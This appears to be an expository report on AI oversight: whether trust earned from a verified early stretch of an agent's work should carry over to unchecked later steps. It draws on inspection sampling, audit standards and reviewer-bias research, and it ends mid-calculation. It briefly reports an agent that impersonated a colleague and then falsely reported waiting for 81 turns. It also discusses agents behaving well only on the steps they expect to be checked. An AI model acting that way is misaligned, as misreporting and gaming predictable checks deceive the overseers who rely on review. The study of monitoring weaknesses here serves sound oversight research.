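# How trust earned by verified early steps carries over to unverified later steps in AI oversight

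## What it means to trust the unchecked rest of an AI's work

Overseeing an AI system means examining its work and deciding whether to accept it. The reviewer, whether a person or another program, rarely examines everything. One common shortcut is to check the beginning and, if it passes, accept the rest. Researchers disagree about when this is safe, and the question matters more as AI systems take on longer tasks.

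Suppose a company asks an AI agent, a program that carries out a task by taking actions on a computer, to move its customer records into a new database. The agent finishes in 40 steps. A reviewer reads steps 1 to 10, in which the agent inspects the old database, makes a backup and tries the transfer on a few records. The reviewer finds no fault and accepts all 40 steps. But at step 27 the agent wrote a rule that drops every customer without a phone number. Steps 1 to 10, which the reviewer has examined and passed, are the *checked prefix*. Steps 11 to 40, which nobody has examined, are the *continuation*.

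### What counts as a step

An agent's *trajectory* is the full record of its actions and their results on one task. A step in a trajectory is fairly easy to define. *Failure as a Process* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2026) follows the usual convention that a step is one turn, with one piece of reasoning and one action. The study covers 1,794 runs of coding agents with more than 63,000 steps in total. That averages about 35 steps a run, so a 40-step task is not unusual.

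Some steps can have much more at stake than others. Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026), in *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, describe an agent in a simulated software company that had to ask a colleague, Alex Turner, where to find some code. The agent renamed its own account "Alex Turner", sent the question to somebody else, and spent the remaining 81 turns reporting that it was waiting for a reply. Of the run's 98 agent actions, only the renaming and the misdirected message changed anything outside the agent, so a reviewer could read nearly all of the run and miss both.

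A *reasoning chain*, the working that a language model writes out on the way to an answer, has no natural boundaries between steps. Most researchers start a new step at each blank line, according to *Reasoning Jury* (2026). Others split the chain by sentence, make the model print special markers between thoughts, or ask a second model to divide it. *TRACES* (2026) reviews these methods and finds no consensus on what a reasoning step is. "The first ten steps" of a chain may therefore be ten short lines or most of the argument, depending on how the chain was divided.

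In a written answer, the closest equivalent to a step is a single factual claim. *DecMetrics* (2025) describes fact-checking systems that split a text into "atomic" claims, check each against outside sources and combine the results into a score. The score changes if the text is split differently. An answer of ordinary length contains many claims. In a manual check for *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs* (2026), two researchers counted 410 claims in 15 responses, or about 27 per response.

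In a case reported in The Volokh Conspiracy's *Defense Counsel Estimated That 90% of the Citations He Used Were Accurate* (2026), a post on a legal blog, a New York appeal court found that a brief cited six cases that do not exist. The opposing party suspected AI. If the estimate counsel offered in his defence was right, a clerk who looked up the first few citations could well have found them all genuine.

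### Why reviewers stop early

Reading all of an AI's work is expensive. *MAADBench* (2026) calculates the cost of human checking for several collections of agent runs. In one, a first annotator spent an average of 35 minutes on each run, and four more rounds of verification took 20 minutes each, for a total of 115 minutes. That costs about $38 per run at $20 an hour, which is far less than most software engineers earn. A lighter procedure in another collection took 84.3 hours for 184 runs, or roughly $9 per run at the same wage.

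Those sums assume that a person can get through the material. The failed runs of search agents in *SearchAuditor* (2026) average 73.1 messages and 65,100 tokens (the word fragments that language models process), about the length of a short novel. The researchers judged unaided reading too slow, so they had a language model mark suspicious passages for the annotators first. Wang and colleagues dropped seven records of more than 200,000 characters because, they said, neither a human nor a model reads something that long in one pass. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, produces thousands of agent transcripts in its tests, each equivalent to dozens of pages, according to its *Transcript analysis for AI agent evaluations*.

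Review capacity already limits some software teams. Kerner (2026), in *AI coding agents are reviewing their own code*, reports on a survey of 377 engineers and engineering leaders, 45% of whom called it the single biggest bottleneck in delivering software. The survey also found that 47% said their organisations rely on coding agents to review the code those agents wrote. A company that sells AI code review sponsored the survey, so the figures deserve some caution. Still, it is hard to dispute the point in *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) that a team does not gain reviewers because its agents can produce more code.

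Giving the reviewer a summary saves time, but *When Agents Act Unwatched* (2026) argues that the work of verification only moves elsewhere, since somebody must still set the agent's permissions beforehand and validate the result afterwards. It also warns that a short summary can hide where the decisive action occurred. For example, "All records transferred" would be a natural summary of the 40-step task, but it would conceal step 27. Sometimes the reviewer cannot check the steps because the record is missing. Ding, Nannapaneni and colleagues (2026), in *Autonomous Research Agents*, surveyed 24 AI systems that carry out scientific research and found that only 38% release the random seeds or execution traces that a reviewer needs to reproduce a run.

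Most review is some form of *spot check*, in which the reviewer fully examines a sample and accepts the rest unexamined. Reading only steps 1 to 10 is a spot check whose sample comes entirely from the start of the work.

### Measuring carry-over

*Carry-over* is the change in a reviewer's readiness to accept later steps that is due to earlier steps having passed. To put a number on it, a researcher needs the *miss rate*, the share of real errors or harmful actions that a reviewer lets through. Then:

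carry-over = miss rate for an error that follows a checked, clean prefix − miss rate for the same error shown alone

Imagine two groups of 100 reviewers. The first group sees only step 27, with enough background to understand it, and 30 reviewers let the faulty rule through. The second group checks and passes steps 1 to 10 before reaching step 27, and 45 let it through. Carry-over is the difference, 15 percentage points. Zero would mean that the clean start made no difference, and a negative result would mean that reviewers became better at catching the error, perhaps because the early steps taught them what the agent was trying to do. The researcher has to know that the error is there, so these experiments usually use a *seeded error*, a fault placed in the material on purpose.

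That last possibility is a problem for the simple subtraction, because the second group has not only watched ten steps pass but also knows more about the task than the first. A third group could separate these two effects by receiving the same background in a neutral description, with no steps to approve. Showing every group a correct version of step 27 also helps. If reviewers with a clean start accept more correct steps as well as more faulty ones, they have become more lenient overall. If they accept only more faulty ones, they have become worse at telling the two apart.

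Few experiments follow this design exactly. The closest template is *AMEL* (Temkit, 2026), which studies language models that grade other material. *AMEL* presents each item to a model either alone or after 5, 10, 20 or 50 earlier verdicts, 90% of which went the same way. Its "bias score" is the share of verdicts that match the earlier majority, minus the same share when the item is presented alone. A similar score could measure carry-over, but *AMEL*'s earlier items are separate code samples, forum comments or meals, whereas step 27 of a database transfer depends on the steps before it.

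A reviewer with positive carry-over may still be acting sensibly. If a clean start does make later errors rarer, a reviewer with limited time may do well to check the continuation less closely, even though they will then miss a larger share of the few errors that remain. Carry-over measures only the change in the reviewer, and whether that change is justified depends on how much less often the agent errs after a clean start.

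### Three things that look like carry-over

Some reviewers would have accepted all 40 steps without reading any. Psychologists have long distinguished such general trust from trust that grows during use. *Adaptive trust calibration for human-AI collaboration* summarises a model by Hoff and Bashir in which people start with a general disposition to trust and whatever they have already learned about a system, then form "dynamic learned trust" as they work with it. Only this dynamic trust can carry over from checked steps to unchecked ones. The trust people start with can still be considerable. In *Usable Is Not Enough* (2026), 22 of 63 people who had briefly tried an AI tool for reviewing scientific literature rated their trust in its unchecked summaries as high.

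*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) gives a clearer warning against confusing initial trust with earned trust. Participants took advice from an AI assistant on five reasoning questions in a row. Their reliance tended to be high in the first rounds and fell only when they saw evidence of mistakes; it did not build gradually with a helpful assistant. An observer who looked only at the fifth round with a good assistant would see heavy reliance and might credit the assistant's good record, though most of that reliance was there from the start. Subtracting the rate at which people miss the same error when it is shown alone removes that starting level.

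Tiredness is harder to rule out. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes "approval fatigue", in which users who must approve command after command from the coding agent stop paying attention. The company later had 1,053 paid testers work through coding sessions in which a plainly dangerous command had replaced one permission request. *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that testers blocked about 17% of these commands early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more earlier requests. Tiredness, habit and carried-over trust explain this decline equally well. Anthropic was also arguing for replacing manual approval with an automatic check. To tell the explanations apart, an experimenter could give two groups equally long sessions, so that both get tired, but let only one group catch a bad command along the way while the other sees only clean requests.

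Reviewers may also miss an error deep in a long record simply because it is hard to find, even if they are fully alert and trust nothing. For *TRAJDEBUG* (2026), three trained annotators independently inspected each step of a set of agent runs, and their agreement on which steps were wrong was 0.538 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect. In *LongRCA Bench* (2026), pairs of annotators looking for the step at the root of a failure chose the same one 40.3% of the time, and 38.1% of pairs were more than 20 steps apart. Zhao and colleagues report much better agreement, between 0.78 and 0.94, but their annotators worked from a draft written by a language model, which may have made their answers more alike. A fair test of whether trust carries over therefore has to give every group the same error and the same amount of reading.

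### The reviewers

People are the reviewers in most of the examples so far, but software does a growing share of the reviewing. A *step verifier* is a model that scores each step of a reasoning chain; *StepWiser* (2025) is one attempt to train such a model. When developers use the scores as rewards in training, the verifier is called a *process reward model*. *Process supervision* means training or checking a system on its individual steps, not only on its final answer.

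An *LLM judge* is a language model that grades or accepts another model's output, such as an essay or a proposed change to a program. A *monitor* reads an agent's trajectory and flags harmful or unauthorised actions. People can be monitors, but models are better suited to the volume. IT Brief UK, a technology news site, reports that OpenAI's system for monitoring its internal coding agents reviews each interaction within 30 minutes of completion and covered tens of millions of trajectories in five months. Models doing this work do not get bored, but they may still read steps 1 to 10 before scoring step 27, and those earlier steps may affect the score.

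### Where the three views part

One view is that ten good early steps are a reason to expect more good ones later, because the same agent did all 40. *The Age of AI Agents Demands A New Scientific Paradigm* (2026) applies this view to AI in science, proposing lighter oversight for agents in fields where they have passed extensive verification.

Another view is that a clean start makes reviewers careless. Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues (2026), in *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight*, asked twelve people to judge the results of a web-browsing agent. One participant who accepted a wrong result explained that "the way it started the trajectory" seemed logical. Another said that after an early error "I immediately know everything else is not reliable". Both judged the whole run by its opening, but the researchers did not vary the opening and so could not measure its effect.

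The third view is that good early behaviour may be strategic, because a system that can tell which steps reviewers check has a reason to behave well only on those steps.

Some findings are consistent with more than one of these. In *Auditing and Controlling AI Agent Actions in Spreadsheets* (2026), people who checked an agent's steps more carefully trusted its output more. They may have learned something true about the agent, or checking itself may have reassured them.

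The views differ on three factual questions. The first is whether later steps are as reliable as earlier ones. If steps are *exchangeable*, meaning that their order carries no information about which of them are wrong, then the first ten are as informative as any other ten. If the *hazard*, the probability that the next step is wrong given that all earlier ones were right, rises as the task goes on, then the first ten make the agent look more reliable than it is. The second question is whether reviewers relax after a clean start, and by how much. The third is which samples catch late errors, particularly if the agent can guess which steps will be sampled. In the database example, ten steps drawn at random would include step 27 one time in four, while a check of the first ten would always miss it.

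## The case for trusting the rest after a clean start

The same agent took all 40 steps of the database transfer, with the same model, instructions and understanding of what the company wanted. A problem that would spoil step 30 might well have shown up by step 10. For example, an agent that had misread the structure of the old database would probably have got strange results when it tried the transfer on a few records. Because the steps share causes, success on some is evidence about the others. A reviewer who ignores that evidence will spend hours checking work that is very likely sound.

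*Counting the Bandages* (2026), a study of how to measure the time that AI saves, describes an experiment in which an AI reviewer was told to count each lookup as 3 minutes and each escaped error as 10 hours. Under those instructions, checking every line is worthwhile only when the error rate is above 4.5%. The reviewer more or less followed this rule. It nearly always checked either nothing or everything, and it switched between the two near the break-even point.

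Checking a steady, well-understood system can lose more value than it adds, so sometimes it is best not to check at all. *Recursive Organization Improvement* (2026) simulates an organisation that can audit a sample of its agents' tasks. A correct task is worth 1, an error deducts 3 and an audit deducts 0.2. With a steady error rate of 4%, the organisation averaged 0.880 per task with no audits and 0.858 when it audited a tenth of them. The simulation does favour the no-audit policy, because the organisation starts with the right belief about which agents to use and an audit cannot repair the output it examines.

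### What ten clean steps are worth

Suppose that every step has the same probability *p* of being wrong, and that the steps are independent for any given *p*. A reviewer who already knew *p* would learn nothing about the remaining steps by checking the first ten. If *p* is 1%, the chance that the other 30 steps are all correct is 0.99³⁰, or 74%, whether or not the first ten passed. Clean steps are informative only because the reviewer is unsure of *p*, and each pass makes low values of *p* more plausible.

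A Beta(1, *b*) distribution is a convenient description of that uncertainty. It gives each error rate *p* the density *b*(1 − *p*)^(*b*−1), so a larger *b* means more confidence that the system is good. With *b* = 1, every error rate from 0 to 100% is equally likely. The expected error rate is 1/(1 + *b*). To find the chance that *n* further steps are all right, average (1 − *p*)^*n* over the distribution:

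∫₀¹ *b*(1 − *p*)^(*b*−1) · (1 − *p*)^*n* d*p* = *b*/(*b* + *n*)

A run of *k* clean checks has probability (1 − *p*)^*k*. Multiplying the prior density by that factor turns Beta(1, *b*) into Beta(1, *b* + *k*), so each clean step adds one to *b*. The chance that the next *n* steps are all correct is then (*b* + *k*)/(*b* + *k* + *n*).

For the database transfer, *k* is 10 and *n* is 30:

| *b* | Expected error rate before checking | Chance the other 30 steps are all right, before | The same chance after ten clean steps |
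|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 3% | 27% |
| 9 | 10% | 23% | 39% |
| 99 | 1% | 77% | 78% |
| 999 | 0.1% | 97% | 97% |

A clean start raises confidence most when the reviewer knows nothing about the system, but even then the odds are nearly three to one against the remaining steps all being free of errors. It adds almost nothing when the reviewer already thinks the system is good. The gain is *kn*/((*b* + *n*)(*b* + *k* + *n*)), which shrinks roughly as 1/*b*² when *b* is large.

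A reviewer who started at *b* = 1 and then saw 98 clean steps in earlier, similar jobs would now be at *b* = 99. Nearly all of the 78% confidence in a good system comes from that longer record, to which the current job's ten steps add only ten more.

How long a record the reviewer needs depends on how much harm a mistake would do. Under the rule in *More Claims, Less Evidence* (Bańka and Chudziak, 2026), a reviewer should accept work only if the probability that it is sound is at least *L*/(*V* + *L*), where *V* is the value of accepting sound work and *L* is the loss from accepting faulty work. If the loss from dropping customers would be nine times the value of a good transfer, the reviewer needs a probability of at least 90%. For 30 unread steps, *b* + *k* must then be at least 270, and the checked prefix contributes only ten of that.

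A reviewer who distrusts prior beliefs can instead calculate the highest error rate that would still produce ten clean steps at least one time in twenty. Solving (1 − *p*)¹⁰ = 0.05 gives about 26%, which is the 95% upper bound on the error rate. At that rate, a system would make about eight errors in the remaining 30 steps. Lowering the bound to 1% requires 299 clean steps in a row.

The same model also limits how much a reviewer should relax. With *b* = 99, ten clean steps reduce the expected error rate from 1% to 0.91%, or by about a tenth. In the earlier invented example of carry-over, a clean start raised the miss rate from 30% to 45%. Together, these changes let about 36% more errors through per step, because the reviewers' attention drops much more than the risk does.

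### Faults that spread and faults that do not

The argument from shared causes is strongest for faults that show up in many steps. In Bańka and Chudziak's model, a piece of work is either sound or contains a fixed number of false claims, and a reviewer checks a random sample. Suppose the 40-step transfer starts with even odds of being sound. Their formula then gives a 93% probability of soundness after ten clean checks if an unsound transfer would have eight bad steps, but only 57% if it would have one. The rule that dropped customers at step 27 affected only one step, so a reviewer could learn very little about it by checking any ten others.

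Single faults are even harder to rule out in longer documents. Bańka and Chudziak assembled artificial documents from claims already labelled true or false and checked five claims in each. When they lengthened documents with two false claims from 10 claims to 80 in total, the share of these faulty documents that passed rose from 22% to 88%. The probability that a passing document was sound fell from 82% to 53%. To keep it at 80%, a reviewer would have to check 5 claims out of 10 but 40 out of 80. They confirmed the arithmetic but did not test real AI output, where errors may cluster. Clustering would make a random sample more or less informative, depending on how the errors are grouped.

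### When the opening can stand for the rest

All of these calculations treat the ten checked steps as a fair sample. The first ten are a fair sample only if the steps are exchangeable, in which case reading from the beginning is as good as drawing at random, and more convenient. Exchangeability can fail in three obvious ways.

The early steps may be easier than the later ones. In the database transfer, most of steps 1 to 10 only look at data or copy it, while the later steps rewrite it. Suppose the early steps have a tenth of the later steps' error rate. Then ten clean early steps provide about as much evidence as one clean later step. With *b* = 1, the chance that the other 30 steps are all correct rises from 3% to about 5%, rather than to the 27% it would reach if all steps had the same error rate. Checking whether later steps really are less reliable requires data on where errors occur.

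Conditions may also change part-way through. *Recursive Organization Improvement* also tests this case, by moving the error rate slowly back and forth between 4% and 25%. An organisation that audited heavily when its recent results left it unsure, and lightly otherwise, did better than one that always audited a tenth of tasks, though by less than 0.01 per task. The first organisation based its estimate only on a sliding window of recent audits. In the formula, *b* has to shrink as the record goes out of date.

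Trusting later steps because of a clean start does the most damage when the system can predict which steps the reviewer will check. If a bad system would behave perfectly on the checked steps, say steps 1 to 10, a clean start is as likely from a bad system as from a good one. By Bayes' rule, it should then not change the reviewer's trust in the system, however many steps were checked.

A reviewer can save time without assuming exchangeability. *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing* (2026) describes a method that chooses which decisions to check based partly on each decision's confidence score. Its guarantee on the number of errors that get through requires no assumption about how errors are distributed over time. However, the auditor has to keep checking throughout, and a reviewer who accepts the rest after a clean start has stopped checking.

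### Inspectors and auditors

Factory inspectors have long cut back their checks on suppliers with good records. Under the US Department of Defense's *Sampling Procedures and Tables for Inspection by Attributes* (1989), inspectors could move to reduced inspection after ten consecutive lots, or batches, had passed normal inspection, provided the samples contained few enough defects and production was steady. A single rejected lot or irregular production sent them back to normal inspection. The international standard ISO 2859-1 works in much the same way. According to SQC Online's *Switching Rules (ISO 2859-1)*, a supplier qualifies for reduced inspection when its score reaches 30 and loses it when one batch fails. SQC Online, which offers calculators for this kind of sampling, calls a constant plan that ignores the history of batches "useless".

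These rules support the general idea well but offer little support for reading only the beginning. The inspectors' trust comes from earlier lots, and they still sample the current one at random. The Department of Defense also wanted each lot to consist, as far as practicable, of one type of product made under "essentially the same conditions", which is the exchangeability assumption applied to a factory. For an AI, ten faultless database transfers might justify reading five steps of the eleventh transfer instead of ten steps, but those five would be drawn at random from the whole run. In *Acceptance Sampling for Agent Output*, a blog post that applies factory methods to coding agents, Pan suggests treating a week's routine updates from one workflow as a lot and warns against mixing workflows, because each has its own defect rate.

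Financial auditors face something closer to a checked prefix, because they often test a company's controls (the procedures that prevent or catch errors in its accounts) some months before the year ends. They must then decide what the result implies for the remaining months. The AUASB's *ASA 330 The Auditor's Responses to Assessed Risks* (2021), an Australian standard that conforms to the international one, requires the auditor to find out whether the controls have changed significantly since the test and to decide what further evidence the remaining period needs. The PCAOB's *AS 2201*, the US standard for auditing a company's internal controls over its financial reporting, is a little more permissive, since asking the company's staff may be enough where the risk is low. The amount of further evidence needed depends on the strength of the earlier evidence, the length of the remaining period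 and the chance that something has changed.

Both standards also allow good results to carry over from one year to the next. Under *AS 2201*, an auditor may reduce testing in later years after considering past results and any changes to the control. Under the stricter *ASA 330*, an auditor may rely on an earlier test only after confirming that nothing relevant has changed, and must repeat the test at least every third audit. *ASA 330* also requires auditors to test controls over the most significant risks in every audit, however good the past results. If an AI reviewer adopted the same rule, it would never reduce its checks on the steps that delete or overwrite customer records.

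Two further conditions apply directly to AI. The PCAOB tells auditors to vary their tests from year to year so that a company cannot predict the checks and prepare only for those. The AUASB warns that finding no misstatements in the accounts is not evidence that the controls work, since there may have been no errors that year for them to catch. Likewise, ten correct steps do not show that an agent would have noticed and fixed a mistake if it had made one.

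In August 2026 the IAASB (2026), which writes the international auditing rules, published proposed revisions for consultation. The AUASB's *IAASB Proposed International Standards on Audit Evidence & Risk Response* (2026) summarises the proposals, which would clarify when auditors may use evidence from an earlier period. They would also drop the requirement to examine every material part of the accounts directly, whatever its assessed risk. Auditing seems to be moving towards more reliance on judgments of risk, with more documentation in return.

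### Autonomy as something to earn

Advocates of "earned autonomy" want to apply the same logic to AI agents, giving an agent more freedom as its record grows. In *Agentic Autonomy Levels*, Osmani (2026) advises software engineers to raise autonomy "only as evidence supporting the higher level accumulates". Osmani would also consider how quickly someone would notice an error and how easily they could undo it. On this view, an agent can deserve more autonomy when rewriting a payment system, if there are strong tests and the changes are easy to reverse, than when doing a documentation task with no agreed right answer.

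In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) turn the idea into a formula. Their agent starts by only observing. Once a person authorises the next stage, it drafts work that a person checks in full, and it can later progress to acting alone. It earns promotion separately for each skill. To qualify, the share of its outputs that needed correction must be below a set limit and lower than it was three evaluation periods earlier, and a person must approve the move. Demotion is automatic when corrections rise. Oddly, an agent with no corrections at all could never qualify, because its rate cannot fall.

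Weber and Taneja acknowledge a more serious problem, which is that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking. In the formula, *k* should count only steps that somebody actually checked, because approving work without checking it raises *k* without adding evidence. They recommend occasionally planting known errors to test the reviewer. *Autonomous Incident Resolution at Hyperscale* (2026), a design for agents that repair computer networks, has the same weakness, because one of its measures for promotion is how often people override the agent. Weber and Taneja's pilot, on 40 to 60 prompts per condition, measured the quality of the agent's outputs but did not test whether skills stayed reliable after promotion, so the central promise of their scheme remains unproven.

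Other proposals differ mainly in how they avoid extending an agent's record too far. *The Agentic Company OS* (2026) assigns trust separately for each skill, so a sales agent might qualify leads alone but only be allowed to draft contracts. A human must still approve legal commitments and large refunds, whatever the agent's record elsewhere. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, lets an agent lose autonomy as well as earn it, for instance when an upgrade to the underlying model makes its results worse.

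Trusting an AI agent after a clean start is like checking all of a new employee's work at first and less later on. *Assurance-Conditioned Continuous Authorization for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) gives a reason to be careful with this comparison. A manager can trust an employee between checks because cutting corners would put the employee's job and reputation at risk, but an agent faces no such penalties. The paper therefore argues that an agent's authority should depend on current evidence and operating conditions, which is harder to arrange for agents that keep learning after release.

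Utah is testing a form of earned autonomy in a pilot with the company Doctronic, in which an AI system renews existing prescriptions for about 190 common drugs. Physicians review the first 250 patients' renewals in real time and the next 1,000 afterwards, according to Stanford Health Policy's *Utah Steps into Autonomous AI Medicine with Prescription Renewal Pilot Program*. Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* instead describes the second phase as a check on 10% of cases. If all 250 initial renewals were free of error, the 95% upper bound on the error rate would be 1.2%, far lower than the bound from ten error-free steps.

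The early results were not that clean. Over the first five months, the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of the renewals that the system recommended. Most of the remaining cases seem less worrying than one would think from that figure, because the physician asked for more information and a second physician usually thought the renewal was fine. Doctronic's own physicians made these judgments, and the state has since begun an independent review. Seven months in, the pilot was still in its first phase. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* reported no serious safety incidents at about three months but said it was too early for firm conclusions.

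Doctronic left injectable drugs off its initial list because it thought them riskier, and Fierce Healthcare reports that the company hopes to add medications once the system has a proven record. A good record with tablets would be some evidence about injectables, since the same system would handle both. But the company separated the two groups by expected risk, so they are not exchangeable, and the first injectable renewals would need close checking of their own.

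## The case that a clean start makes reviewers less careful

Decades of research on pilots, radiologists, auditors and teachers suggest that what people have already seen affects how well they examine the next item, even when the item is identical. A reviewer who reads all 40 steps of the database transfer might therefore still miss a mistake near the end. This casts doubt on the argument for trusting a clean start, which depends on ten passes being ten equally good pieces of evidence.

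Several mechanisms could make reviewers less careful after a clean start, and they need different remedies. The experiments supporting these mechanisms either predate AI agents or are unrelated to them, and none tests a case where the early steps are faultless and an error appears late.

### Anchoring on the first results

*Anchoring* is the tendency of people's estimates to stay too close to a starting value. In *Judgment under Uncertainty*, Tversky and Kahneman (1974) spun a wheel of fortune in front of people, asked whether the percentage of African countries in the United Nations was higher or lower than the number it landed on, and then asked them to estimate the percentage. The median estimate was 25% among people who saw 10 and 45% among people who saw 65. Paying people for accuracy did not reduce the effect.

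Unlike the number on the wheel, ten checked steps do give a reviewer some information, so another of Tversky and Kahneman's experiments is a closer comparison. High school students had five seconds to estimate a product written either as 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1 or in the opposite order. The median estimate was 2,250 for the descending version and 512 for the ascending one, and the right answer is 40,320. Tversky and Kahneman attribute the low estimates to people multiplying the first few numbers and then not extrapolating far enough. A reviewer who judges 40 steps by the first ten is doing something similar, and will underestimate the risk if the later steps are riskier.

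Anchoring also makes long tasks look safer than they are. In a study that Tversky and Kahneman describe, most people preferred to bet on drawing a red marble seven times in a row from a bag that was 90% red than on drawing one once from a bag that was half red. The chance of seven in a row is 48%, but people overestimate it because they anchor on the 90% chance of a single draw. Likewise, a reviewer who believes that each step is 99% reliable may feel almost sure of the last 30 steps, although about one in four such stretches will contain an error.

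Professional auditors anchor too. In *Anchoring and adjustment in probabilistic inference in auditing*, Joyce and Biddle (1981) asked some auditors whether serious executive fraud occurred in more or fewer than 10 of every 1,000 companies that the big accounting firms audit, and asked others the same question with 200 in place of 10. The auditors who started from 10 then gave estimates about a third as high as those who started from 200, according to Collins in *Heuristics in corporate decision making*. The starting numbers differed by a factor of 20, so the auditors clearly used some of their own knowledge, but a threefold difference is still a large effect for an arbitrary number.

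In 1982, Kinney and Uecker found results consistent with anchoring in two ordinary audit tasks, judging whether a company's figures were plausible and judging its controls from a sample. They suggested that auditors should form their own expectation of a figure before looking at the one in the company's books. This might help because, as Chapman and Johnson argue in *Anchoring, Activation, and the Construction of Values* (1999), an anchor brings to mind whatever fits it and makes whatever doesn't fit harder to think of. After ten good steps, a reviewer may find it easier to think of reasons why the eleventh is fine.

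### Complacency with steady automation

People who supervise a machine that behaves steadily may stop watching it closely, which researchers call *automation complacency*. In *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) had 40 people operate a flight simulation for four half-hour sessions. The participants steered and managed fuel by hand while an automatic system checked for malfunctions, and they had to catch any that it missed. The system caught a constant share of malfunctions for some participants and alternated between a low and a high share every ten minutes for the others. After about 20 minutes, participants with the constant system were substantially worse than the others at noticing the malfunctions it missed.

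*Adaptive Automation and Human Performance* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) describes a similar experiment with 24 people in more detail. Every ten minutes there were 16 malfunctions, and the system caught either 14 or 9 of them. After the first 40 minutes, people whose system varied between these two rates were catching more than 80% of the malfunctions it missed, while people whose system stayed at one rate still caught few. When the researchers switched the system off for the last 20 minutes, the people used to a constant rate improved but did not catch up.

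People whose system consistently missed seven of every 16 malfunctions were not significantly more watchful than people whose system consistently missed two. This suggests that the system's consistency, rather than a good record, made people careless. However, the experiment split 24 people between several conditions, so it could easily have failed to detect a modest effect of the record.

The 1993 experiment also showed a limit to complacency. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, whether or not the system's reliability varied. Complacency may therefore depend mostly on where busy people direct their attention. In the 1992 experiment, the researchers had told participants to focus on steering and fuel, so participants arguably neglected monitoring in part because they were following instructions.

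### Missing faults because they are rare

A clean start also teaches the reviewer that faults are rare, and people are bad at finding rare things. In *Rare items often missed in visual searches*, Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) cut the share of images that contained a target in an artificial baggage-screening task from 50% to 1%. The miss rate rose from 7% to 30%, according to *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect*.

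Experts also miss more targets when targets are rare. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013) slipped 50 cases with cancer and 50 without into a hospital's normal breast screening work over nine months. Six radiologists later read the same 100 cases in a separate session, where half the cases had cancer. Radiologists missed 30% of the cancers in normal work and 12% in the session, according to the trade report *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*. The cancers were the same, so their difficulty cannot explain the gap.

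Rarity seems mainly to make people demand more evidence before they report a target. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) pooled 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It used signal detection theory, which separates a person's ability to tell targets from everything else (sensitivity) from how much evidence they need before reporting one (the criterion). When targets were rare, the criterion was higher by about 1.8 standard deviations, while sensitivity did not reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, since the smaller studies tended to report larger effects. If reviewers of AI work respond the same way, a clean start will make them more lenient towards all steps but no worse at telling good steps from bad.

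To minimise the total cost of mistakes, a reviewer should indeed demand more evidence when faults are rare, and flag a step only if the evidence favours "faulty" over "correct" by at least this ratio:

((1 − *p*) / *p*) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

Here *p* is the share of steps that are faulty. Suppose a reviewer misses 7% of faults and wrongly flags 7% of correct steps when half the steps are faulty. If *p* drops to 1% and both mistakes are equally bad, the required ratio rises from 1 to 99. In the standard version of the theory, which assumes bell-shaped noise, the reviewer should then miss 53% of faults, more than Wolfe's volunteers missed. But if a miss is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the ratio should stay at 1 and the reviewer should still miss only 7%. Losing customer records for good is probably far worse than rereading a correct step, so a reviewer of the database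 transfer has little reason to be less careful.

Caruso and colleagues found a larger shift in experiments where people learned after every trial whether they had been right. When targets are rare, nearly all of that feedback confirms that there was nothing to find. Without feedback, people who sort items into categories sometimes do the opposite and broaden the category as true examples become rare. A reviewer who sees a passing test after each step might therefore become more lenient, while one who gets no feedback might start flagging trivial faults.

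Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026), in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, argue from an experiment with 60 people that rare targets are missed mainly because people's minds wander. This may be compatible with the explanation that people adopt a higher criterion. Somebody who drifts off and answers "nothing there" by default will miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms, just as somebody with a higher criterion would.

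People can also overlook one kind of fault because it is rare. The Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed* reports on a screening game whose players spotted 92% of the illegal items that appeared more than 1% of the time, but only 27% of those that appeared less than 0.15% of the time. A reviewer who reliably notices failed commands could still miss a rarer fault, such as a rule that silently drops customers.

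### The halo effect in marking

In the *halo effect*, a good impression of one part of someone's work improves judgments of the other parts. Malouff, Emmerton and Schutte (2013), in *The Risk of a Halo Bias as a Reason to Keep Students Anonymous During Grading*, asked 159 university teachers and teaching assistants to grade a student's oral presentation. Some saw a good presentation and others a poor one. All then graded an unrelated piece of writing by the same student. Those who had seen the good presentation gave the writing significantly higher marks.

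In *Thinking, Fast and Slow* (2011), Kahneman describes the same problem in marking exams. When he read each student's essays one after another, he gave a student who wrote a strong first essay the benefit of the doubt on the next. He switched to marking every student's first essay before anyone's second, and found that each student's marks then varied more from one essay to the next.

Because of the halo effect, a reviewer can see a fault and still let it through. Suppose the agent deletes a table without giving a reason. A reviewer would probably ask why if the agent's early steps had been messy, but might assume there was a good reason if the agent had started by making a careful backup.

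### After the reviewer notices a fault

So far, everything suggests that late faults get through more easily. But a fault that the reviewer does recognise may do more damage to trust after a clean start. Hogarth and Einhorn (1992), in *Order Effects in Belief Updating*, set out a *belief-adjustment model* that makes this prediction. A person's belief *S* lies between 0 and 1, and each new piece of evidence has a strength *s* between −1 and +1. When people judge evidence as being for or against a claim, the model updates their belief like this:

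- after good evidence, new *S* = *S* + *β*(1 − *S*)*s*
- after bad evidence, new *S* = *S* + *αSs*

The constants *α* and *β* measure how sensitive the person is to bad and good evidence. Because the model multiplies bad evidence by *S*, a strong belief falls further than a weak one.

Suppose a reviewer's trust in the agent starts at 0.5, and both constants are 0.5. Let a clean step have a strength of +0.2 and a recognised fault a strength of −0.8.

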